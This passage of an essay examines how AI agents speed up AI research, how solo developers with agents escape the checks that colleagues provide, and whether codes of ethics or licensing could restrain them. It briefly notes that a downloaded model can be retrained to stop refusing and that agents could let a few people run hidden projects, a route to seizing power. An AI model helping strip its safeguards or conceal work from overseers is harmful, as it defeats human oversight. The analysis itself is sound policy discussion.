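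Karpathy ran the loop for about two days on a small model. The agent tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 of them helped. Those changes also worked in a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned this program by hand, so an 11% gain from two days of unattended work is impressive.

The loop has some weaknesses. An agent that judges every change by five minutes of training will reject a method that helps only in long runs or large models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past progress to methods whose benefits grow with scale. The agent also can't accept a change that makes results worse now but allows a bigger improvement later. And if it tries enough changes, some will appear to help by luck.

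The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more careful test, in which luck affected the results. METR had six AI models work on the same speed contest that produced Muon. It wanted to find what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human starts to achieve more for the money than an agent.

METR estimated the human effort by interviewing two of the most active contestants and by having an AI model assess the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this estimate very uncertain, and the contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

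Each agent started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 on compute and its own running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when checked. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

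The test was hard because these agents started from a program that dozens of people had already spent nearly two years improving. Agents can also do better with more money. Those that Prime Intellect ran on idle chips beat a human record in a related contest, at a cost of at least $40,000. A comparison in dollars may not suit a small group, though. A student with free evenings doesn't charge $150 an hour, so for that student human work is much cheaper than METR's figure, while the agent costs just as much.

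### Success on longer and messier tasks

METR's best-known measure of AI agents is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Task length is how long the people took, not how long the model works, which may be a few minutes.

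The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

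Results from everyday research are much weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates probably correspond to a time horizon of two or three hours on this work, about a tenth of METR's figure.

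Naam regards this gap as decisive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because the tasks have to be scored automatically, while real research is messy. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. He is right that nobody should read 27 hours as the length of an ordinary research assignment that an agent can be trusted with. But progress has not been slow, since success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

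Success also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. They managed 69% on communication tasks, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without agents, a lone developer would need colleagues to watch a training run overnight. Launching a run is harder to hand over to an agent, and a mistake can waste a lot of expensive chip time.

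Agents also seem to complete most of a job more often than all of it. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write software that behaves the same way. In May, none of nine models fully solved any of the 200 tasks. EconoTimes reports that by 22 October, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 18.5% of them and passed at least 95% of the checks on another 70.5%. Someone who can find and fix the last few faults will get far more out of such an agent than someone who can't.

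PostTrainBench may be the most relevant benchmark for small groups, since most of them alter existing models rather than pretrain their own. An agent gets a small base model, one H100 and ten hours, and has to fine-tune the model to do well on a given test. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that the average score rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 within about six months. Versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%, though those developers had much more time and compute than the agents. Several stronger models have come out since Opus 4.6, so the gap has probably narrowed. Clark expects that within two years an agent will be able to pick an open-weight model and improve it for a chosen purpose without help.

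Agents do best on tasks where a computer can check whether they have succeeded. In September an alignment research organisation called Resolution used them to translate a famous 1964 theorem in geometry into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In a week the agents wrote about 600,000 lines for an estimated $135,000, and a researcher stepped in only about 30 times. Pretraining is similar, because every experiment ends with a score that shows whether the model improved. This probably helped Mirendil a great deal. There is no comparable score for deciding whether a model is safe to release, so agents may be much less useful for that.

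### Compute, judgement and access to agents

Mirendil thinks the limits on a project like this are now compute, data and the judgement of the person directing the agents. For pretraining a large model, compute is still the biggest limit. Few individuals have $10 million, and Mirendil's larger models need more. The company rents Google's AI chips under a partnership it announced in August, and both Google and Nvidia have invested in it. Inc. Russia points out that Mirendil still has far less capital and computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic.

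A survey at OpenAI also suggests that chips are scarcer than people. Researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These are hypothetical answers from people who have plenty of both, but an outsider with agents and no chips would presumably feel the shortage even more.

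Agents are also expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. At the median rate, a month of 20 working days would cost $48,000.

Judgement matters most where compute costs little, as in fine-tuning or small experiments on new methods. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent has an even chance of getting each one right. If nobody catches its mistakes, the chance that it gets all 20 right is about one in a million. A good researcher makes the project possible by spotting failures early and asking the agent to try again. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. Nobody has measured how well an ordinary programmer can supervise agents in this way, and we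 can't infer it from Mirendil's experiment because the people who work there aren't ordinary programmers.

Access to the best agents depends on the companies that make them. Anthropic and other large developers forbid customers to use their models to build competing products, according to vc.ru's *Стартап Mirendil, разрабатывающий ИИ-инструменты, которые ускоряют создание других ИИ-моделей, привлёк $200 млн*, and Anthropic has called this standard practice. A developer who obeys the rule can use open-weight models instead. Early this year, Epoch AI estimated that these were about four months behind the best closed models. If that lag still holds and time horizons double every 3.6 months, open-weight agents can handle tasks a little under half as long as the best closed agents can, which is inconvenient but hardly a barrier.

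Comparing public models understates the large companies' lead over outsiders, because the companies also use models they haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's own research. According to the blogger thezvi, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

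Agents may therefore let a small group do far more than it could before, even if it falls further behind the frontier. The group's added ability may matter more for safety than the wider gap, because a model doesn't have to be the best to be dangerous. A group that could once only fine-tune an existing model may soon be able to build a capable model that no large company has tested.

### Fewer people who could object

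If a project needs a hundred people, any of them can argue with the plan, refuse to do their part, resign, or tell a regulator or a journalist. Suppose each has a 2% chance of reporting something seriously wrong. The chance that at least one does is 87% with a hundred people, 33% with twenty, and 2% if the person in charge has a single colleague. The percentages are invented and colleagues influence each other, so the real figures would differ, but a report would still be more likely with more people. The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic, except that here a larger number of people makes the outcome safer.

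A developer who works alone with AI agents has no human colleagues, so laws that protect employees who report dangers don't help. The developer is also less likely to have the kind of conversation that changed Connor Leahy's mind about releasing his copy of GPT-2, unless they seek it out, as he did.

Colleagues also catch honest mistakes. If agents write more than 99% of the code, one person can't read all of it carefully, and a second agent that checks the first may miss the same errors. An agent might refuse a harmful request, but not if its user has downloaded the model and trained it not to refuse.

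Someone with agents, money and a project to hide would no longer have to persuade a team of engineers to keep quiet. Mirendil-Base is not an example of this danger, since about 20 people at the company could presumably see what the researcher was doing. The change matters less for hobbyists, most of whom never had colleagues on their projects, than for work that used to require a team. It also affects large companies, where a few executives with enough agents could run a project that most of the staff never hear about. Davidson and colleagues describe this as one of the routes to a seizure of power.

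## Experiments and surveys: whether codes of ethics change what developers do

A developer who works alone has no colleagues to object, so a lot depends on their own judgement. Professional associations publish codes of ethics partly to improve it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and professionals, has had a code since 1972 and calls it a basis for ethical decision making. When ACM revised the code in 2018, three researchers at North Carolina State University tested whether it influences ethical decisions.

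### Eleven dilemmas

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the backbone was the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or "unsure", in 11 situations. Seven came from questions that programmers had posted online, and four from an earlier experiment on business students.

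In one dilemma, a developer can either copy data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home or stay late at the office. It resembles a real case in which an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took code home and soon left to work for Uber. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 41 of 49 (84%) said they would stay late, as did 47 of the 56 (84%) who hadn't seen it.

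That dilemma was fairly easy, but the code made no clear difference to a harder one either. The harder dilemma resembles the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Professionals were asked whether they would write software that evades a test. In each group 21 said yes, which was 43% of those who had seen the code and 38% of those who hadn't.

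McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people who had seen the code and those who hadn't on any of the 11 dilemmas, among students or professionals. This is decent evidence against a large effect, but the study could have missed a small one. With groups of about 50, when answers are split evenly, a gap has to be about 19 percentage points to be significant, and larger after correcting for testing 11 dilemmas. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others, and even that gap wasn't statistically significant.

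The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only the additional effect of the code of ethics itself. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, with nothing at stake. They also spent only a few minutes with the document, so the experiment can't show the effect of years of professional training or the fear of losing a licence.

News stories may have more influence. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. Only one professional mentioned the scandal. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their decisions resemble notorious cases might work better than a code. But students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

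Codes seem to do better in other fields. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies, mostly about business, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect, including the experiment on business students that they were adapting. Another study found that codes did little to stop information systems staff from misusing computers, and that a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) cites 57 interviews about business codes, which suggested that fewer than half of the codes influenced anyone's behaviour.

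Many later papers cite the ACM experiment, but nobody seems to have repeated it with developers. The claim that codes don't work in computing therefore rests heavily on one study of 168 people.

### Expulsion and its limits

A code could also work through punishment, even if reading it does not change what developers do. The ACM enforcement procedures, as they stood in 2022, apply only to members of the association and its special interest groups. They cover members' "professional activities", which may not include a weekend project. A complaint must normally arrive within 180 days of the offence. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to bans from conferences and journals and, at most, expulsion. If a contested case goes to ACM's full Council, three-quarters of all Council members must vote for the penalty.

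Such cases are rare. ACM receives five to ten complaints a year under the code, and only two to five of them fall within the code's scope and have enough evidence to investigate, according to a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine. It receives about 100 complaints a year under its publication rules. ACM also keeps most proceedings confidential, so other developers seldom learn that anyone has been punished. It has considered disclosing more, but its lawyers warned of a significant risk of defamation claims.

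In one case that it did publicise, ACM imposed its heaviest penalty. In June 2021 it expelled Tao Li, a professor at the University of Florida, and banned him from publishing in its journals and conference proceedings until 2036. Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* explains that he had corrupted peer review at at least three conferences, in one instance by having a student draft reviews of the student's own paper. The ban is a serious punishment for a professor, whose career depends on publishing, but it would matter very little to someone like bloc97, who published on Reddit.

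The other large associations have similar powers, but members they expel can still work as programmers. According to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) can investigate members and outsiders who take part in its activities, but the most it can do is end someone's membership. BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, expects its members to meet higher standards than the general law sets and can expel those who don't (BCS, 2022).

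Most developers are never subject to these rules. Of the 105 professionals in the ACM experiment, only 51 had heard of the association and 39 knew that it had a code. ACM has roughly 100,000 members worldwide, while common estimates put the number of software developers at 25 million or more. Even if every ACM member were a developer, they would make up only about 0.4% of developers, and many members are academics or students.

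### The makers of a deepfake tool

People outside the associations sometimes write their own ethical rules. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people who developed, supported or used a free program for making deepfakes. The project began when its first leader copied face-swapping code an anonymous user had posted on Reddit. Later leaders rewrote the code and published a statement that they wouldn't support unethical uses, including pornography made without consent. Discussing pornographic content on the project's forums led to an immediate ban.

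Widder and colleagues chose the project because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other deepfake developers probably care less. Even in this project, most interviewees thought they could do little about misuse, and some didn't consider it their responsibility. One compared the project to a paint manufacturer, which nobody blames for an offensive painting. Others thought nothing they did would stop deepfakes from spreading. Discussing a probable attempt to influence an election with the program, one leader said the people behind it would otherwise have used a different app.

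He may well have been right, which is what makes the unilateralist's curse so hard to escape.

The project's licence also shaped how its developers saw their duties. They had released the code under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use, copy and alter it for any purpose. The free software movement calls the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022) reports that the Free Software Foundation opposes even licence terms that forbid using software for torture, because it considers them unenforceable. One of the project's leaders had helped to choose the licence but later complained that it left him with no control over users. By then it was practically impossible to change, because many anonymous contributors would have had to consent.

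The leaders discussed adding a filter to block pornographic images, or a watermark to identify the videos as fake. They decided against both because anyone could delete them from the code. One leader also feared that users would move to a copy of the program with no filter and no moderators, and the project would lose what influence it had. Another participant thought a filter would still stop many people who couldn't program and only wanted the finished video. That seems plausible, but one good programmer could undo much of the benefit by publishing a version without the filter.

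So the leaders relied on refusing to help. They banned people who asked for advice on making pornography, but one leader admitted that users with that aim don't usually announce it. Another leader sometimes discovered pornographic uses from crash reports the program sent him. He tried to ignore those uses because the reports helped him fix bugs.

Open code does make some harms easier to prevent. One participant described a closed deepfake app in which the author had hidden software that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In an open project, other programmers can find and remove such software. Widder and colleagues distinguish harms like this, which come from how a program is built, from harms that come from using a program that works as intended. Openness helps less with the second kind, because nobody can see what users do with the code.

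Outside pressure had more effect on the project. Google had removed it from search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord, the chat service, had banned some of its members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. GitHub also required a code of conduct for contributors before it would remove the login page. The project's rules therefore came partly from its members' consciences and partly from pressure by companies it depended on.

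One of the interviews is weak evidence that a professional code can have a lasting influence. A former photojournalist who ran a deepfake marketing firm said that the firm still followed journalists' standards. This is only one person's account of himself, but the ACM experiment couldn't have detected an influence that takes years to form.

### Deadlines, pay and ethics courses

Surveys of employed developers suggest that many have ethical concerns but get little help in acting on them. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners, 37% of them developers, and found that they often lacked support in dealing with ethical problems. Women, disabled people, and Black, Indigenous and other people of colour reported concerns more often, and members of marginalised groups felt more able to act on them. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025),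 in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, combined 51 survey responses with seven interviews and concluded that organisations seldom turn ethical guidelines for AI into everyday engineering practice. They recruited some participants through their own contacts, so the results may not be typical.

Deadlines are one obstacle. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes interviews at three Finnish healthcare start-ups, which an earlier research team had chosen because it expected ethics to get more attention there than elsewhere. The developers thought transparency was desirable but didn't formally pursue it, and they had no plans for handling unexpected behaviour from their systems. When the interviews turned to accountability, one answer was, "Our responsibility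 is to keep the project on schedule."

Hobbyists don't work to a commercial schedule, but the deepfake developers still found reasons not to add a filter. Removing commercial pressure doesn't seem to be enough to change what developers do.

Better ethics teaching is another common proposal. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All came from institutions that taught some AI ethics. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Those who had applied to companies whose conduct conflicted with their stated concerns often explained that they needed the money or that unethical employers were impossible to avoid.

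The survey had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so the courses may have done some good that it couldn't detect. Abdalla and colleagues also review research on first-year students, whose interest in ethics and confidence in handling ethical problems rose after a single ethics module in a technical course. Extra modules in the same semester didn't raise their confidence further. Scores fell between semesters and recovered after another module. This suggests that ethics teaching needs to be repeated regularly, but the students rated themselves, and their scores may be a poor guide to how they would behave.

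A job search is also a hard test of ethics teaching, because a graduate who turns down an employer can lose a year's salary. A hobbyist who holds back a model usually gives up only attention, and perhaps a later job offer. Ethics teaching might work better when doing the right thing requires less sacrifice, but these studies didn't test that.

### Something to point to

Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers behind the ACM experiment, still thinks it admirable for the association to keep its code up to date, according to NC State (2018). The better arguments for codes do not depend on people behaving differently after reading one. Gogoll and colleagues consider codes too vague to guide engineers, but they describe two other purposes that codes can serve, neither of which the ACM experiment tested. Codes give people a standard for judging a colleague's conduct, and they help define what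 it means to belong to a profession.

An engineer whose manager tells them to hide a safety fault can answer that the profession's rules forbid it, which is easier than defending a personal opinion. The IEEE code (2020) commits members to supporting colleagues who follow it and to not retaliating against anyone who reports a violation. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice (Short Version)* records that ACM and the IEEE Computer Society have approved their joint code as the standard for teaching and practising software engineering. An employer could write the joint code into a contract, and a lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful engineer would have done, though a court might not accept that.

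This defence is reasonable, but none of these studies measured how often a code helps someone refuse. At Volkswagen, software engineers objected to management about the cheating software but didn't report it to the authorities. Codes of ethics existed at the time and may have encouraged the engineers to speak up, but they didn't prevent the fraud.

A developer who works alone has no colleagues to cite a code of ethics, so only outsiders can. The researchers who condemned GPT-4chan conceded that their field had no agreed norms for releasing models, and a widely accepted code would have given them a rule to cite. Yannic Kilcher, who released the model, could have ignored that rule too, but a site such as Hugging Face could make it a condition of hosting a model, much as GitHub required a code of conduct from the deepfake project.

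## The record of licensing software engineers, and proposals for AI

Losing a licence, unlike expulsion from the ACM, can end a person's right to work. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, which provides some evidence of how licensing works in practice.

### Texas

Since 1937, Texas has required anyone using the title "engineer" professionally to hold a licence as a Professional Engineer (PE). In June 1998 the state's engineering board added software engineering to the branches in which it issues these licences.

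The normal route to becoming a professional engineer (PE) takes about eight years. Candidates must earn an accredited four-year degree, pass an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, gain four years' experience, pass a second exam, and get recommendations from other PEs. Nobody had written a second exam for software, so Texas relied on a waiver that let people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, skip both exams if more PEs than usual recommended them and they passed a closer review. By May 2002, 44 people held a current licence in software engineering, including staff of IBM, Motorola and Lockheed Martin.

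In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, two professors at Rice in Houston reviewed the first four years of licensing and concluded that it had had practically no effect, good or bad. No student had asked them about it, and graduates who had joined Texas software companies told them it was basically invisible there. The professors had been sceptical from the start and wanted this answer, but 44 licences in a state as large as Texas suggest they were right.

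### Regulate first, or wait for the knowledge

In early 1999 the ACM set up a panel on licensing. The panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, and the board replied that it wanted to protect public safety. The panel agreed that nobody knew how to devise a test that could guarantee that a person who passed it would write safe programs. *Not Now, Not Like This*, which explains the ACM's decision to oppose licensing, points out that programming had no equivalent of a building code. Some panel members wanted to help anyway, because they thought licensing was inevitable. The majority feared that the ACM's involvement would falsely reassure people that somebody knew how to guarantee safety. In May 1999 the ACM's Council voted against licensing and withdrew from work on the Texas exam. A year later the ACM also left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society,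 because it thought the committee had become too concerned with licensing.

David Parnas, a software engineering pioneer who taught in Canada, supported licensing. He argued that society regulates a profession when its members serve people who can't judge their competence, when mistakes can do great harm, and when good practice depends on knowledge that has to be learned. Governments began to regulate engineers after boilers exploded and bridges collapsed. Software now does jobs in aircraft and medical devices that mechanical parts used to do, so Parnas thought the same reasoning applied. He also believed that most well-known software failures came from neglecting simple, accepted design principles. If he was right, an exam on those principles might help prevent such failures.

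John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired an ACM task force on safety-critical software, which is software whose failure can injure or kill people. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), they describe how poorly the existing engineering licensing system suited software. The fundamentals exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. All questions had to be multiple-choice because candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective marking. The examiners typically took three years to update a test. Safety-critical software also had no agreed body of knowledge. The exam tested only for minimal competence, and Knight and Leveson doubted that anyone would accept a stricter one while programmers were in short supply.

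Parnas conceded some of this. Ontario had licensed about 300 software specialists by then, and he thought many of them lacked computer science knowledge he considered essential. The two sides mostly disagreed about what should come first. Parnas wanted regulators and computer scientists to work out the required knowledge together, and some members of the ACM's panel hoped licensing itself would make the field mature. The ACM's Council thought licensing people before anyone knew what to test them on would do more harm than good.

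### Who was exempt, and who turned up

Nearly every American state exempts engineers who work for a company or the federal government from needing a licence. As a result, Knight and Leveson concluded, virtually everyone who designs or writes safety-critical software would be exempt. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers were licensed professional engineers (PEs), but only about 10% of electrical engineers were. Even when the law requires a PE to approve a design, only the person who signs it needs the licence.

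The rationale for the exemption is that a large company can assess its own engineers, whereas a family that hires one to check its roof can't tell a good engineer from a fraud. This assessment protects the company better than it protects the public, since the people a faulty product injures didn't choose the engineer.

Applied to AI, the same rule would exempt everybody employed at OpenAI or at a small start-up. It would probably also miss hobbyists who give their models away, because they aren't selling engineering services. It would mostly cover freelance consultants, who are not the main concern.

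Software engineers got their own Professional Engineer (PE) exam in 2013. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), two IEEE bodies and the Texas board developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Supporters had high hopes for the exam and counted 40 states that required some software engineers to have a licence. But NCEES, the council that sets American engineering exams, reported that only 81 candidates had taken it in the first five sittings. Nineteen registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two sittings, and it dropped the software exam after April 2019.

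The very low turnout shows that software engineers won't volunteer for an expensive credential when employers don't ask for it. Hardly anyone needed the licence in this trial, so the result is very weak evidence about how a licence that all software engineers had to hold would work.

### Alberta's fight over a job title

Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, tried to enforce the title more strictly. In December 2021 it sued Jobber, an Edmonton software company that had advertised for software engineers. The case also involved Getty Images, operating in Alberta as iStock. Only three people at the two companies had permits to practise engineering, and APEGA wanted an injunction to stop the companies from calling the others software engineers. Jobber's chief executive said the company might leave the province, according to The Logic's *Alberta to exempt software engineers from regulatory oversight,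 ending long-standing conflict*.

The Court of King's Bench refused on 9 November 2023. It held that these employees were not practising engineering and that the title followed the norms of their industry, according to Mondaq's *Software Engineer an industry norm or a professional designation*. The government was already pursuing Bill 7, which would let people call themselves software engineers without a licence. The day after the ruling, the heads of Canada's other engineering regulators objected to the bill in a letter to the premier, Engineers Canada's *Concerns regarding Bill 7* (2023). The law came into force on 7 December. APEGA appealed the ruling the next day, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the case as moot in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Eye On Regulation* (2024).

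This makes Alberta an exception to the general Canadian rule that reserves the title. CBA Alberta's *Bill 7* describes a law that covers "software engineer" or a similar title, whereas APEGA (2024) says that only "software engineer" is exempt, so it isn't entirely clear whether the exception extends to titles such as "machine learning engineer".

The dispute was only about words in a job advertisement, but the technology companies had enough influence to get the law changed. A licence that controlled who could build AI would cost them far more, so they would presumably fight it much harder.

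### Sharma's plan for AI engineers

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants a much stronger licence than the one Texas tried. Sharma first set out the idea in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and developed it in detail in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*.

Sharma's process would start with a law requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. She prefers one federal licensing board to fifty state boards. The board would include members of the public as well as engineers, and would begin by defining AI engineering. Training a model would count, but the board would decide whether compiling the training data or testing the model also counts. Applicants would have to complete standardised training and show that they are competent. Sharma also wants AI degrees to require courses on safety and ethics, which very few do now.

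The board and professional associations would then write binding technical and ethical standards for each field in which people use AI. Her model is the diagnostic manual used by American psychiatrists, which thousands of experts worked on for six years. She considers the ACM's code threadbare by comparison. She answers the objection that AI is too young for such standards by saying that professionalisation would force the field to mature, an argument the ACM's Council rejected in 1999.

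Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards, for instance by failing to check training data for bias or privacy violations. The board would investigate and hold a hearing in serious cases, and the engineer could appeal. Penalties would range from censure and fines to suspension and loss of the licence.

People harmed by an engineer's work could also sue for malpractice. Courts would apply the standard of customary care, under which other experts testify about what competent members of the profession do. An engineer who had followed a respectable minority opinion would not be liable. If the standards required engineers to record their decisions, injured people could more easily prove what went wrong, and insurance would make it more likely that there was money to compensate them. Knight and Leveson expected a much worse result, in which juries and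 insurers would gradually decide what good engineering is. That seems a real danger until the profession has clear standards, which AI doesn't yet have.

The last part of the plan would give engineers the power to refuse an employer. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, an engineer could tell a manager who wanted to skip a safety test that doing so would put her licence at risk. She could also keep her licence if she left to start a rival company.

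The best argument for the plan is that the risk of losing a licence gives engineers a much stronger reason to refuse than a code of ethics does. But a company can look for a more compliant engineer, and AI agents reduce the number of engineers it needs to persuade. One advantage is that the sole researcher behind Mirendil-Base would be easy to hold responsible, but the board would have to decide whether an engineer may sign off on software that no human has read in full.

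### When publication reaches the public

Sharma wouldn't require a licence for everyone who works on AI. She distinguishes the practice of AI engineering from the science, and would exempt people who explore the technology in research laboratories or "diffuse open-source communities". In her view they aren't building systems for public consumption, just as a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. She accepts that their work may need some other kind of regulation.

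The comparison holds up for a lot of research. bloc97's formula for longer context windows was an idea, and other people had to put it into a model before it affected anyone. The comparison works much less well for open-weight models. An experimental drug stays in the laboratory until somebody gets permission to give it to patients, but strangers can use a model's weights the same afternoon a developer uploads them, without needing permission. Unaffiliated users' models account for a large share of downloads on Hugging Face, so plenty of what hobbyists release is for public consumption.

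One of Sharma's examples is hard to reconcile with the exemption. She writes that Meta could not force its employees to release highly capable models as open source if the profession decided that doing so was against the public interest. A licensed engineer at Meta could then lose her career for publishing weights that an unlicensed volunteer would still be free to publish.

The exemption still makes some sense. If a company built a medical product on a volunteer's model, the engineer in charge would need a licence and would have to check the model first, which would give patients some protection. But this check wouldn't stop users who intend harm, such as someone who wants to make pornographic deepfakes of a classmate, because they wouldn't hire a licensed engineer.

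Defenders of open release could also argue that a doctor needs a licence to treat people but not to write a medical textbook, and that releasing weights should not require one either because it too is a way of publishing knowledge. This seems right for small or specialised models. The argument becomes less convincing as models improve, because a textbook helps only readers who can understand and apply it, whereas a capable model can do much of the work for someone who can't.

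Release might be a better place to draw the line than commerce. Anyone could experiment, but somebody with a licence would have to approve publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of capability. That would make the exemption consistent, but it would regulate exactly the communities that Sharma wanted to leave alone.

### The engineers' society and the computer society

Two professional bodies have their own proposals. NSPE believes that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety, in fields such as energy, water, healthcare and transport, should meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. This view is unsurprising, because the society has always campaigned for engineering licences. The new rule would miss most of the people who build such systems unless the states also dropped their exemption for company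 employees, which NSPE doesn't address.

In Britain, BCS (2024) wanted the government to make Chartered status, its senior professional qualification, a licence to practise in key areas of computing such as AI. Anyone removed from the register could then no longer practise in those areas, like a doctor who is struck off. The proposal followed the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software. According to UKAuthority, BCS had also called for safe ways to report unethical managers.

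BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) makes a more modest proposal. It recommends that professional registration become a condition of public-sector technology jobs, including those of contractors, and that government bodies use a public register for high-impact roles, such as work on automated decisions about essential services. Because the rule would apply only to government hiring, it doesn't require anyone to define AI engineering for the whole economy. It resembles the laws that require a PE to sign the plans for a bridge, which are probably the main reason civil engineers get a licence. Parnas had complained that software had no similar laws.

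BCS, which runs the register it wants the government to use, commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults in August 2025. In the poll, 85% thought IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code, and 82% wanted people in high-impact AI roles to have Chartered or registered status. Support might fall if people expected to pay for registration through higher prices.

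A small developer might have to register under this scheme to sell software to a hospital trust, but would not have to register to post a model on Hugging Face.

### He Jiankui and the crime of practising without a licence

In medicine, licensing rules have been enforced against people outside the profession. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. A third child was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues, none of whom was qualified as a doctor, of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

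A medical association could have done nothing to He Jiankui because he had no membership to lose, but a court could punish him under criminal law, which bars people without a licence from treating patients.

The case is less encouraging as an example of prevention, because the conviction came after the births. According to the court, He Jiankui's group had forged an ethics approval, and doctors who knew nothing about the editing implanted the embryos. So licensed professionals took part and didn't stop the procedure. Chinese lawmakers also seem to have thought the offence fit the case poorly, since they later made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime. That law took effect in March 2021 and applies to licensed doctors too.

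It's not obvious what the equivalent act would be in AI. Training a model is far too broad, since it would cover anyone who retrains GPT-2 as a hobby. A minimum model size would exempt hobbyists, but GPT-4chan and the models behind the first deepfakes would also have fallen below any sensible minimum. Selling AI for use on patients is easier to define, but medical devices already have their own rules, and a rule about selling wouldn't cover people who give their work away.

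Publishing the weights of a highly capable model is a better candidate for licensing because it happens on a particular day, affects other people, and is hard to do by accident. Deciding which models to cover is difficult, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, which somebody has to test before release, and on whether something just as dangerous is already online.

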